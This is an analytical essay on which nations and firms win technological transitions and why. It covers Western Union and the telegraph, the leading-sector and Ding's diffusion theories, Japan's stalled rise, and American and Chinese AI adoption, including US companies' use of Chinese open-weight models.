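# How institutions come to dominate technological transitions, and the supporting institutions they depend on

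## What dominant and supporting institutions are

When a major technology spreads through an economy, some nations, companies and public bodies gain far more wealth or power from it than others. The inventor is often not among them. Economists, historians and political scientists have offered several explanations for who wins, and most give a large role to the organisations that support the winner, such as the schools that train its workers, its lenders and suppliers, the courts, and the government that lets it operate. The same question now arises over artificial intelligence, whose developers depend on chip makers, power companies and states. Older technologies are easier to judge because their outcomes are known.

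### The American telegraph

Samuel Morse hoped to sell his telegraph patent rights to Congress and have the Post Office build a national network, rather than run a telegraph company himself, according to Invention & Technology's *The Selling of Samuel Morse*. Congress gave him $30,000 for a 40-mile trial line between Washington and Baltimore, which he finished in May 1844. The Post Office took over the line in 1845 and made it the world's first electrical communications service open to any paying customer. Morse and his partner Francis Smith twice asked Congress for money to extend it to New York, without success.

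Private companies then took up the invention. According to Nonnenmacher's *History of the U.S. Telegraph Industry*, Morse's agent, Amos Kendall, could not raise interest in a unified national system, so he sold the rights piecemeal to regional investors. By 1851 the census counted 75 companies with 21,147 miles of wire. A message from Boston to St. Louis might cross the lines of five firms, and if it was garbled or lost, none of them took responsibility. After a series of mergers, Western Union absorbed its last two large competitors in 1866, which left it with over 90 per cent of the market.

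Part of Western Union's advantage was better service, since a single firm that carried a message the whole way had a reason to carry it carefully. Nonnenmacher (1996), in *Law, emerging technology and market structure*, found that telegraph entrepreneurs also bought up patents, signed exclusive contracts with railways and the press, and refused to connect competitors to their lines. A later U.S. Supreme Court judgment describes one such contract, from October 1866. A railway building west across Kansas agreed to supply Western Union with poles and a first wire, carry its men and materials free, give it a free office in one depot, and pay up to half the salary of the operator there. The railway also promised not to let any other telegraph company build along its track without Western Union's written consent. In return, Western Union carried the railway's own messages free across the region.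 The Court eventually held the contract invalid. The contract is good evidence of the support a dominant company could command, but poor evidence that such support made the company dominant, because the mergers came first. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, traces a law that Congress passed in July 1866 to those mergers.

Britain also began with private companies. By 1868, five large ones ran most of the inland network, amid complaints about errors, delays and prices. Parliament handed the system to the Post Office in 1870. BT Group Archives' *Private Telegraph Companies* notes that states on the Continent had owned the telegraph from the start. American reformers wanted public ownership too, but never got it because Western Union's lobbyists blocked almost every bill. All these places used much the same technology under different rules about who could own it.

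### Organisations, rules and roles

The word "institution" commonly means either a set of rules or an organisation. In *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) used it only for the rules of the game: formal rules such as laws and constitutions, informal ones such as norms and conventions, and the way people enforce them. He called the players organisations, which include firms, trade unions, universities and regulatory bodies. The distinction matters to him because the rules shape which organisations form. For example, he remarked that pirates will organise if the rules reward piracy.

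Ordinary usage is looser. The economist Richard Nelson notes in *Physical and Social Technologies, and Their Evolution* that many writers call Harvard or IBM an institution. Both senses are of some use in studying technological change, since Morse needed a patent law (rules) and a Patent Office willing to apply it in his favour (an organisation). An institution, then, is a lasting organisation or a lasting set of rules that organisations follow.

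A technological transition is the period in which a new technology displaces older ways of working across an industry or an economy. The dominant institution is the nation, firm or kind of organisation that holds the largest share of output, profit or decision-making power once the technology has spread. A supporting institution supplies what the dominant one needs and cannot easily provide itself. One organisation can play both roles. American railways, for example, were powerful businesses that also supported Western Union, which supported them in turn.

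Support comes in several kinds:

- Skills. Massachusetts businessmen, dissatisfied with the training on offer at Harvard, paid to bring the Massachusetts Institute of Technology into existence, as Nelson (1996), in *The Evolution of Competitive or Comparative Advantage*, recalls.
- Finance. In 1845 a group of British investors bought a major stake in the telegraph of William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone for £115,000. Venture capital was scarce in the United States, which is one reason Morse turned to Congress.
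- Standards. The Post Office wrote bylaws for running Morse's first line, and private telegraph companies later took them into their own.
- Law. From 1793 to 1836 anyone could obtain an American patent by paying a fee, and the courts sorted out the overlaps. After 1836 the Patent Office examined each application, so a patent became something an investor could buy with some confidence.
- Infrastructure. When the British Post Office took over the private telegraph companies it acquired 1,874 offices at railway stations and 1,058 others, by the count in Grace's Guide's *Postal Telegraphs*.
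- Political permission. Western Union kept it for decades. The British companies lost it in 1870.

A firm can rent an office within a week, but it depends on other institutions to train a generation of engineers and to pass the laws it lobbies for. The Kansas contract also shows that an institution may support one company partly by excluding the next.

### Complementarity

Two things are complements when having one raises the value of the other. Take a factory that can install new machines, train its workers, do both or do neither. Its output in each case is:

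| | Untrained workers | Trained workers |
|---|---|---|
| Old machines | 10 | 11 |
| New machines | 12 | 20 |

The new machines add 2 units without training (12 − 10) and 9 with it (20 − 11). Similarly, training adds 1 unit with old machines and 8 with new ones. If the two effects were independent, doing both would give 10 + 2 + 1 = 13 units instead of 20. The other 7 come from the combination, and there is no sensible way to credit them to the machines or the training alone.

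In general, write *f*(*m*, *t*) for output, where *m* is 1 if the factory has the machines and 0 if it does not, and *t* does the same for training. The two are complements when

*f*(1,1) − *f*(0,1) > *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,0)

The left side is what machines add with training, and the right side is what they add without it. If the left side is smaller, machines and training are substitutes. More than two practices are complements when each is worth more the more of the others are already in place.

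The railway and the telegraph were complements in this sense. Telegraph companies needed a cleared route across the country, and railways, which ran trains in both directions on single tracks, needed to know where the trains were. The alternative was a second track. Nonnenmacher cites an estimate of $957 million for double-tracking the American system in 1893, when Western Union's entire book capitalisation was $123 million. The comparison is rough, since a company's book value is not the price of dispatching trains, but the gap is wide. The telegraph and the second track were partly substitutes, because each made head-on collisions less likely and so reduced the need for the other. It took time for people to recognise that railways and telegraphs were complements. American railways did not use telegraphy until 1851, and before then the wires beside the track were a nuisance that sometimes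 sagged and caused accidents.

Adding costs to the example shows why complements tend to come in sets. Suppose machines cost 3 units and training costs 3. A factory that buys only the machines spends 3 to gain 2, and one that only trains its workers spends 3 to gain 1. A careful manager who tests one change at a time will reject both and stay at 10, although the pair costs 6 and adds 10. The same happens whenever machines cost more than 2, training costs more than 1 and the two together cost less than 10. At those prices, a factory that already has both has no reason to give up either. Both positions are therefore stable, and a factory can't move from the worse to the better by making one profitable change at a time.

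Getting both the machines and the training is harder when different parties control them, as is usually the case. A manufacturer buys the machines, while a school or a government pays for much of the training, and neither gains much by moving first. A country that has both can therefore stay ahead of one that has neither, even if it keeps no secrets. A visitor who copies only the machines will gain only 2.

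Nelson gives a further reason why whole sets are hard to copy. He argues that ways of organising people are generally harder to specify, reproduce and test than physical technologies. Farmers could see that hybrid corn paid better than the old seed. A firm that admires a competitor's quality circles, in which small groups of workers meet to solve production problems, will find it harder to tell what the circles contribute or whether its own version is the same. He grants that the machinery and the organisation are not easy to separate in something like mass production.

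The extra 7 units might go to the factory's owner, to the trained workers through higher wages, or to the maker of the machines through a higher price.

### What counts as winning

Winning can mean a large market share, a large profit, higher productivity for a whole nation, or political control. Western Union had both a large market share and a large profit, keeping roughly 30 to 40 cents of every dollar of revenue in the late nineteenth century. Its customers also gained, as the average price of a message fell from $1.09 in 1867 to 30 cents in 1900. The telegraph had made markets work faster even before Western Union's rise. Grain prices in Buffalo lagged New York's by four days in 1846, but they moved together in 1848, after a telegraph line joined the two cities. Such gains raise a nation's productivity but may not appear in any telegraph company's accounts.

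The British Post Office gained full control of the country's inland telegraph. According to *A Comparison of the Postal Telegraph Movement* (2000), it offered cheap and accessible service, but soon ran a large deficit and held back the telephone. Whether it succeeded depends on whether it is judged by its control of the telegraph, its service, its finances or its effect on the telephone.

Which institution counts as dominant also depends on the date. Western Union turned down the chance to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent for $100,000. In 1945 it was still the leading telegraph company, but the telephone company AT&T was much larger.

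Scholars who ask "who wins?" often have different winners in mind. Some want to know why one nation overtakes another, some why an industry flourishes in one place, some why one firm takes the profit, and some why a state gains or loses control. A firm can prosper in a declining country, so explanations that seem to conflict may both be true. Nelson describes a real disagreement, over why Japanese car makers succeeded. James Womack and his colleagues credited only what the firms did, and held that American firms could do the same if they chose. Masahiko Aoki stressed the Japanese system of finance and employment that sustained those firms' methods. If Aoki is right, an American company that copied the methods without the system would lack the support they depend on, like the factory that bought only the machines.

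### The explanations and where they part

Much of the argument about nations depends on diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of an economy. Diffusion can differ greatly between countries that have the same invention. Western Union's *The proposed union of the telegraph and postal systems*, an 1869 pamphlet against a government telegraph, reported that the United States had one telegraph office for every 7,549 people in 1866, while Britain and Ireland had one for about every 13,750. The company was defending its own interests, and its figures do not fully support the case for private ownership. Switzerland's state-run telegraph had one office for about every 10,000 people, which was more per person than Britain's private companies had.

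Diffusion matters most for general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and lead to further inventions in those industries. Electricity is the standard example. The telegraph probably doesn't qualify, since railways, meatpackers and stock exchanges all used it only to send messages.

The oldest of the main explanations is that a nation pulls ahead by dominating leading sectors early. These are new, fast-growing industries built on a recent invention, such as cotton textiles. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding holds instead that the nation that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains the advantage. He says this depends on its skill infrastructure, his term for the schools, training systems and technical societies that widen the pool of people able to apply the technology. Nelson argues that technology, firms and supporting institutions coevolve,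 each changing in response to the others. The economist David Teece, who writes about firms, argues that the profit from an invention often goes to whoever controls its complementary assets, such as factories or distribution. Economists who study lock-in give more weight to an early lead, perhaps accidental, that makes one option the best choice for everyone who comes later. Political accounts start from who has the power to make the rules, and North himself held that formal rules usually serve those with the bargaining power to write them.

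These accounts disagree on whether inventing first matters more than adopting widely, whether inventors or the owners of other assets collect the gains, and how far governments choose the winner. They also disagree on whether supporting institutions lead to dominance or result from it. The telegraph provides evidence for both views, since the patent reform of 1836 came before Morse had a patent to sell, but the Kansas railway signed its contract when Western Union was already dominant.

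## Which nation leads: the first to invent or the widest to adopt

In 1850 Britain was the most productive large economy in the world, and by 1914 the United States had overtaken it. Scholars of international relations call such a change an economic power transition. Most of them think new technology had much to do with this one, but they disagree about how. The older view is that the rising nation gained more by dominating leading sectors. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that it gained more by spreading a general-purpose technology widely, even one that foreigners had invented.

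### Leading sectors and the product cycle

The economist Walt Rostow supplied much of the economics behind the older view. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he argued that economies grow unevenly, with a few young industries growing fast and stimulating growth in others. British cotton was one of his main examples. Cotton mills gave work to suppliers of machines, coal and buildings, and drew people to towns such as Manchester, where shops and banks followed. The industry was also large, and Eric Hobsbawm's *Industry and Empire* (1968) put cotton goods at 40 to 50 per cent of the value of British exports between 1816 and 1848.

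Political scientists turned this into a theory of national power with the help of the product cycle, an account of how industries move between countries that the economist Raymond Vernon published in 1966. Simplified, the cycle has four steps:

1. A firm in a rich country invents a product and makes it at home, near the engineers and customers who help to improve it. It has no competitors yet, so it can charge well above cost.
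2. The firm exports the product, and foreigners pay the high price too.
3. The design settles down. Competitors learn to copy it, and the firm builds plants abroad to hold its markets.
4. Production moves to wherever costs are lowest. The price falls towards cost, and the country that invented the product may end up importing it.

Most of the gain therefore comes early. Robert Gilpin, in *The Political Economy of International Relations* (1987), took this to mean that a leading nation's advantage is always running out, and that the nation has to start new cycles to replace the old ones. Early profits help it do so, because firms spend part of them on research. High wages attract skilled people, some from abroad, and local suppliers learn from demanding customers. The government taxes the resulting income and can spend the money on its armed forces. George Modelski and William Thompson, in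 *Leading Sectors and World Powers* (1996), traced the pattern back to Song China in the tenth century and linked the rise of each later world power to bursts of innovation in a few industries.

The theory, as Tufts University political scientist Daniel Drezner summarized it, is that great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors" (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*). Espen Moe added in *Governance, Growth and Global Leadership* (2007) that a nation stays ahead only if its government can overrule the owners of the last period's leading industry, who tend to resist the next one.

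If the first nation to invent takes the lead, a nation needs deep expertise in a few places, such as research universities and corporate laboratories like the one General Electric opened in 1900. It also needs a government willing to back promising industries, as Japan's trade ministry did in 1976 when it brought five competing electronics companies into a joint programme of chip research. And it has reason to guard what it knows, as Britain did by forbidding skilled artisans to emigrate until 1824 and restricting exports of textile machinery until 1843.

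The difficulty with the theory is one of size. A nation's productivity growth is roughly the sum, over all its industries, of each industry's share of output times its own productivity growth:

*g* ≈ *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + …

Suppose a leading sector makes up 5 per cent of output and its productivity grows by 8 per cent a year. It adds 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points to national growth. A technology that adds half a point a year to productivity growth in industries making up 80 per cent of output contributes just as much, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points. To drive an economy's growth by itself, a leading sector has to be very large or greatly benefit other sectors. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), Robert Fogel estimated that the United States of 1890 would have lost less than 5 per cent of its output without railways, because canals and wagons could have carried much of the freight.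 That is a large loss, but smaller than Rostow's account would suggest, since he made railways central to America's industrial take-off.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding starts from the premise that a technology has no economic effect until people use it. A general-purpose technology has potential users in almost every industry, as he explained in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, so the nation that adopts it well can gain in almost all of them at once.

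These gains come late because each industry has to rearrange its work. When American factories first bought electric motors, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. They saved much more once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then put up single-storey buildings and place the machines in the order of the work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David dated the surge in factory productivity to the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened.

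The long delay weakens the inventing nation's advantage. Over forty years, an invention can spread abroad through journals, exported machines and migrants, so a head start of three or four years matters little. Importing the thousands of people who can fit the technology to a bakery, a shipyard or an insurance office is much harder. Ding therefore gives first place to skill infrastructure, especially institutions that train large numbers of competent engineers with a shared body of knowledge. A nation can have too few of these engineers even if it has brilliant inventors.

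| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains are largest | Early, while few firms can make the product | Decades later, after many industries have adapted |
| What the leader does best | Invents, and holds a temporary monopoly | Spreads the technology through its own economy |
| Where growth appears | In a few new industries | In many industries, old and new |
| Which institutions matter most | Research universities, corporate laboratories, industrial policy | Ordinary engineering schools, training systems, technical societies |

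A nation can be good at both inventing and adopting, so Ding looks for periods in which one country led in invention and another in adoption to tell the theories apart. For each of the three industrial revolutions, he sorts the new technologies into leading sectors and general-purpose technologies and compares the historical record with each row of the table.

### Britain: cotton and iron machinery

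In the first industrial revolution Britain's main competitors were France and the Netherlands. Cotton has the better claim to be the leading sector. Its famous spinning machines date from the 1760s and 1770s, and the industry grew very quickly afterwards. Ding's alternative is iron machinery, which spread more slowly through cotton, mining, metalworking, transport and other trades. He argues that Britain's productivity lead opened gradually and across many industries, a pattern that fits iron machinery better than cotton.

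Economic historians disagree about whether British growth was broad. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley argue that rapid technical progress in these decades was largely confined to cotton and a few other industries. Peter Temin's *Two Views of the British Industrial Revolution* (1997) tested their view against trade figures. If only a few industries had improved, he reasoned, Britain should have imported most other manufactures, yet it exported many of them. Harley and Crafts replied in 2000 that Britain was crowded and had to import food, so it would have exported many kinds of goods to pay for it, whether or not it made them especially well. Ding's reading holds only if something like Temin's view is right.

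The comparison with France supports his argument better. France had outstanding scientists and, from 1794, the École polytechnique to train elite engineers. Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and adapt machines, and its societies and evening lectures brought them together with scientists and manufacturers. If elite training had been decisive, France should have done better than it did.

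### The United States: machine tools and land-grant colleges

Ding's strongest case is the United States, because it can be compared with Germany. Before 1914 Germany led the world in much of industrial chemistry, including synthetic dyes. Under leading-sector theory, that made it a natural successor to Britain, but the United States became the productivity leader.

The general-purpose technology in Ding's account is interchangeable manufacture, in which specialised machine tools make parts so alike that any one will fit any product of the same model. American armouries developed the method for guns, and makers of sewing machines adopted it, followed by makers of bicycles and cars. The industries used similar milling machines and lathes, so a mechanic trained in one could take those skills to another.

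Ding gives two figures relevant to how far the method had spread. Machine intensity, the amount of machinery in use relative to the workforce, was more than twice as high in the United States as in Britain or Germany. The period's "great inventions", such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, produced only 29 per cent of American productivity growth between 1899 and 1909. The second figure is evidence against the leading-sector theory, because most growth evidently happened outside the new industries, but it does not show that machine tools produced the other 71 per cent. Electricity is itself a general-purpose technology, and it falls within the smaller share because most of its gains were still to come in 1909.

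American manufacturers had another reason to use a lot of machinery. In *American and British Technology in the Nineteenth Century* (1962), H. J. Habakkuk argued that labour was scarce and expensive in the United States, so employers there had more to gain by replacing workers with machines. Stephen Broadberry's *How Did the United States and Germany Overtake Britain?* (1998) is a bigger problem for Ding's argument. Comparing the countries sector by sector, Broadberry found that American manufacturing was already well ahead of British manufacturing in 1870, and that the United States overtook Britain as a whole mostly because people left farming and productivity in services rose. Ding can answer that machines and trained people made services more productive too, but then gun-making and bicycle-making cannot be central to the explanation.

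The land-grant colleges are Ding's main example of skill infrastructure. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave each state 30,000 acres of federal land for each of its senators and representatives, to pay for colleges that would teach agriculture and the "mechanic arts". The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received part of its state's share. The number of American engineering schools rose from six in 1862 to 126 in 1917. Most of these schools did little original research and taught standard methods to large numbers of students. Engineering societies, meanwhile, worked to make screw threads and other parts uniform across industries.

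Ding counts 4,459 mechanical engineering students in the United States, against about 2,600 students in all full-time higher technical education in Britain. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the United States had nearly twice as many people. The British figure also leaves out apprentices and evening students, who made up much of the British system. But the Americans were probably still ahead, because the British figure covers every technical subject and the American one covers only mechanical engineering.

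### Japan: a leading sector without a transition

Japan's experience in the 1980s and 1990s is the most damaging case for the leading-sector theory. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and by the late 1980s made about half the world's semiconductors. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but Japan's total factor productivity growth, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain, fell from 2.4 per cent a year in 1983–91 to 0.2 per cent in 1991–2000. American productivity picked up in the second half of the 1990s. Ding argues that the two countries diverged because computers spread faster and further through the American economy, above all in services, and because American universities had trained many more people in computer science.

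A country that invents first may also adopt widely, so in most periods it is hard to say which mattered. Japan helps with this problem in the other two cases because it had the inventions, or at least the industries, without the wide adoption. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen of the University of California, Irvine, make this point in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), a set of reviews of Ding's book with his reply.

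In the same roundtable, David Kang of the University of Southern California objected that Japan was too small. He compared a Japanese population of 130 million with an American one of 350 million and concluded that Japan would have needed three times America's output per person to match its total output. Kang's figure for the United States is too high. The country had about 250 million people in 1990, but even with that figure Japan would have needed almost twice American output per person. Ding replied that he measures power by economic size and efficiency together. In the early 1990s Japan's total output reached 71 per cent of America's and its output per person about 85 per cent. China's total output is now around 65 per cent of America's, and it is further behind in efficiency than Japan was. Japan was therefore a serious challenger by Ding's measure, but his reply does not really answer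 the objection that a country with half as many people was unlikely to take the lead.

Kang also blamed Japan's reluctance to reform its economy, and good independent evidence supports this. Property and share prices collapsed at the start of the 1990s. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Ricardo Caballero, Takeo Hoshi and Anil Kashyap, 2008) found that banks kept lending to insolvent companies, which held back healthier competitors and lowered productivity in the industries where such lending was common. Slow computerisation can hardly explain all of the fall from 2.4 to 0.2 per cent. Japan's record is strong evidence that leadership in electronics was not enough, but weaker evidence that a shortage of software engineers was the problem.

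### How well the history supports Ding

Three cases are very few for a theory of this scope. Ding also tests statistically, across a much larger group of countries, whether those with a stronger base of software engineering skill took up computers faster. This helps with the first half of his argument, that skills lead to adoption, but it cannot test the second half, that adoption leads to world leadership, because only a handful of countries have ever been candidates for that position.

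Ding also had to decide what to count as a general-purpose technology, and scholars' lists vary widely. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar named 24 in *Economic Transformations* (2005), beginning with the domestication of plants. In the same year, Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau concentrated on electricity and information technology. Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam added little to British productivity growth before 1830, and electricity had its main effect on American factories in the 1920s. So the most familiar general-purpose technologies of the first two industrial revolutions had their main effects too late to explain how the leader first got ahead. Ding relies instead on iron machinery and interchangeable manufacture, whose timing fits better. He may well be right about both, and historians of technology have long taken machine tools seriously. But anyone who can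 choose a technology from a long list after the event has a good chance of finding one that fits.

Drezner, who had himself summed up the leading-sector theory, now grants that scholars paid too much attention to leading sectors. But he complains that Ding's theory is "purely retrospective", since no one can be sure today whether AI or, say, green technology will prove to be general-purpose. Ding answers that one can make a reasonable guess. Sergio Petralia, for instance, takes the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many technical classes they fall into. This count should separate a broad technology from a narrow one, although it can't show which of two broad technologies will do more for productivity.

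Wei and Solingen raise a similar doubt about skill infrastructure. They want Ding to specify in advance what makes a system effective, rather than infer its quality from the success that followed. Ding concedes that the form has varied, from the evening lectures of British mechanics' institutes to American computer science degrees. He says these institutions share the function of widening and systematising engineering knowledge. That description is fair, but broad enough to fit many institutions in the countries that fell behind.

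Industrial growth seems to have created some of the demand for training. London got its mechanics' institute in 1823, well after British industry had begun its rise, and American engineering schools multiplied while American industry was booming and could employ their graduates. But there is also evidence that skills contributed to growth. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compares English counties and finds that industry grew most where wages had been low and mechanical skills already high. *Engineering Growth* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, 2022) uses the American land-grant programme to isolate differences in the supply of engineers that did not simply reflect local demand, and finds that counties with more engineers in 1880 are richer today. Together these studies make it likely that engineers helped the places where they lived. They can't show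 whether engineers put the United States ahead of Germany, because each compares places within one country.

Drezner also complains that Ding leaves out politics. Adopting a technology creates losers, who may fight it, and the benefits can take decades to arrive, after the politicians who backed it have retired. Wei and Solingen give the example of American politicians who have blocked renewable energy. Ding accepts much of this. He observes that a policy for one leading industry has a small group of winners who will lobby for it, while the people who gain from better technical training are scattered across the economy and often don't know they benefit. He suggests that decentralised education systems may cope better, because they can respond to demand without a national decision. If so, the United States owes some of its advantage to its decentralised political structure, which wasn't designed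 for this purpose.

### The American and Chinese approaches to AI

American policy on AI has mostly followed leading-sector reasoning. Its main goals have been to have the best model and to keep the most advanced chips and techniques out of China. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, Ding describes policymakers as "fixated" on stopping leaks. He thinks they would do better to train more people, or at least to stop turning away Chinese students, who add to America's supply of AI engineers.

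The product cycle in AI is very short. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites an American developer's finding that in September 2026 the newest model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download the Zhipu model. An inventor whose monopoly lasts five months has little time to profit from it, unless it can always have the next model ready, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. The committee believes that Chinese developers have shortened the cycle through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones.

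On the leading-sector view, then, the United States is ahead but has to work to stay there. Ding also expects it to do well, for a different reason. He judged in his book, and argued again in an interview with The Wire China, that the United States was "better positioned to develop the skill infrastructure suitable for AI". China had impressive numbers for research spending, scientific papers and patents, but it trailed in software engineering and in ordinary businesses' use of digital technology. Kang is less sure. Ding's own book reports that higher productivity accounted for 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007, and Kang takes this as a sign that China is rather good at putting technology to use.

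Current adoption figures only partly support Ding. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* describes the United States as the world leader in AI innovation but 21st in adoption. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts the share of working-age Americans who use AI at 31.3 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 33.0 per cent in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's next release. The world average in the second quarter was 18.8 per cent. The United Arab Emirates was first at 70.1 per cent and Singapore second at 64.3 per cent, while South Korea had reached 40.6 per cent.

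The available figure for China is older. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) gives Microsoft's estimates as 15.4 per cent for China and 26.3 per cent for the United States, probably for the first half of 2025. The United States has a clear lead on these estimates, but the true Chinese figure could be much higher. Microsoft works largely from activity on Windows computers, with an adjustment for other devices, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in parts of China.

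These numbers also measure something narrower than Ding's idea of diffusion. Microsoft counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period, so a student who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as an engineer who rebuilt a production line around it. Victor Seow, a Harvard historian who also took part in the roundtable, asked whose metrics are used to judge a technology a success, a question that applies here. Measures of business adoption vary even more than Microsoft's figures for individuals. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them. In September 2026, 55.9 per cent of the American businesses whose spending the payments company Ramp can observe paid for an AI product. In a McKinsey survey in the spring, nearly nine in ten respondents worldwide reported that their organisation used AI regularly, but over a third of them worked for organisations with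 revenue above $1 billion. None of these figures measures how much more a business produces by using AI.

China's official approach is closer to Ding's advice than America's is. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) contrasts the American interest in artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people at every mental task, with a Chinese idea of "general AI" aimed at raising manufacturing productivity and building models for particular industries. Most Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download, alter and run them. The commission describes a loop in which low prices and open weights bring in users, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. Ding's original doubts were about a separate matter, whether Chinese factories and offices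 have enough people who can use the models well.

### American companies that adopt Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models have spread far beyond China. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and American developers for 15.8 per cent, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* notes their quick uptake in Africa and Latin America. American companies are also among the keenest users.

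In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China began to investigate why, focusing on Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises their November report. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which the public learned only when an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash told the committees that it had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. The committees call the three companies illustrative, so these cases do not show how common such adoption is. The report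 also puts the Chinese share of downloads over the previous year at 41 per cent, but a downloaded model may never be used.

The companies have ordinary commercial reasons. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to The Wire China's *Cheap and Open Source Chinese AI Models Are Taking Off* (2025). The committees' chairmen are critical of the practice, but they acknowledged in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026) that companies may choose Chinese models for their capability, cost and ease of customisation. The Select Committee's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that American policy largely leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. In the most recent independent ranking the investigators consulted, the best American open-weight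 model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

Neither theory quite predicted this split between invention and adoption. If the committees are right about distillation, American laboratories made many of the advances, Chinese companies turned them into cheap models, and American companies used those models. A leading-sector theorist would count this as a loss for the United States, because Chinese competition shortens the period in which American developers can charge high prices. On Ding's theory it could be a gain, because Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing and any improvement in the two companies' productivity benefits the American economy. Britain gained in much the same way from selling iron machines to its own brewers and miners, although here a foreign competitor supplies the technology free of charge.

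The committees worry about dependence. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery, who accuses China of using state money to kill off competition and expects companies to ignore security whenever a product is cheap. The committees compare the models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese company. Chinese AI developers are currently losing a lot of money, with state support, and some have begun to require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models.

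Wei and Solingen asked in their review whether reliance on foreign platforms could obstruct a nation's adoption of a technology. Ding's theory deals mainly with domestic institutions and barely addresses this. Evidence from DoorDash suggests that the danger is real but smaller than with Huawei. DoorDash estimated that replacing a Chinese model deep inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately. Beijing cannot take back weights that a company has already downloaded, but it could withhold later versions, and American users would then have to switch or fall behind.

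The committees' recommendations draw on both theories. The committees want to punish distillation, which would protect the inventor's lead, and to bar Chinese models from federal systems and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models. The programme would do the most for adoption, because a ban without a comparable American model would leave many users with more expensive or less useful alternatives.

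## How industries and their supporting institutions grow up together

American engineering schools and American industry grew together, so either may have helped the other. Ding's theory is mainly about what the schools did for industry. Richard Nelson and other scholars of coevolution think an industry usually helps build the institutions that later support it, and they look for evidence by following the same industry in several countries.

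### Nelson's account of a new industry

In the mid-1990s Nelson and his colleagues compared seven industries in the United States, Japan and Western Europe: organic chemicals, computers, software, semiconductors, medical devices, drugs in the age of biotechnology, and numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions. Nelson described the results before the study was complete and called some of them personal impressions.

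A new technology usually first appears in several clumsy versions, and nobody knows which will sell. Small firms enter with different versions, and many soon leave. In some industries a single design then takes most of the market. Firms committed to other designs drop out or move into small niches. The rest build larger plants to make the winning design cheaply, which raises the cost of entry. Nelson took this part of the account from earlier writers and doubted that it applied to every industry. He found dominant designs in computers and semiconductors. But no single drug or medical device meets every need, and small software firms kept entering long after a few firms had become very large.

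As an industry takes shape, the people in it notice their common interests and form a trade association, which can lobby for convenient regulations, public money or protection from outsiders. Companies also need trained staff and a better understanding of why their products work, since a new technology often arrives before the science that explains it. Universities respond, sometimes by creating a discipline. American universities developed chemical engineering to meet the needs of chemical companies, and the computer gave rise to computer science. Courts and legislatures have to settle new questions, such as who can own a biotechnological discovery. Government agencies may start programmes too. The US Department of Defense brought numerical control into existence for its own purposes, and the armed forces funded much of the early research on computers and bought most of the early machines.

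These steps don't always come in the same order. Massachusetts chartered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1861 and teaching began in 1865, earlier than in Nelson's account, which has local businessmen founding it in the late nineteenth century. The American electrical and synthetic chemical industries hardly existed then, so MIT's backers can't have had them in mind. MIT adapted to them later, for instance by starting a course in chemical engineering in 1888.

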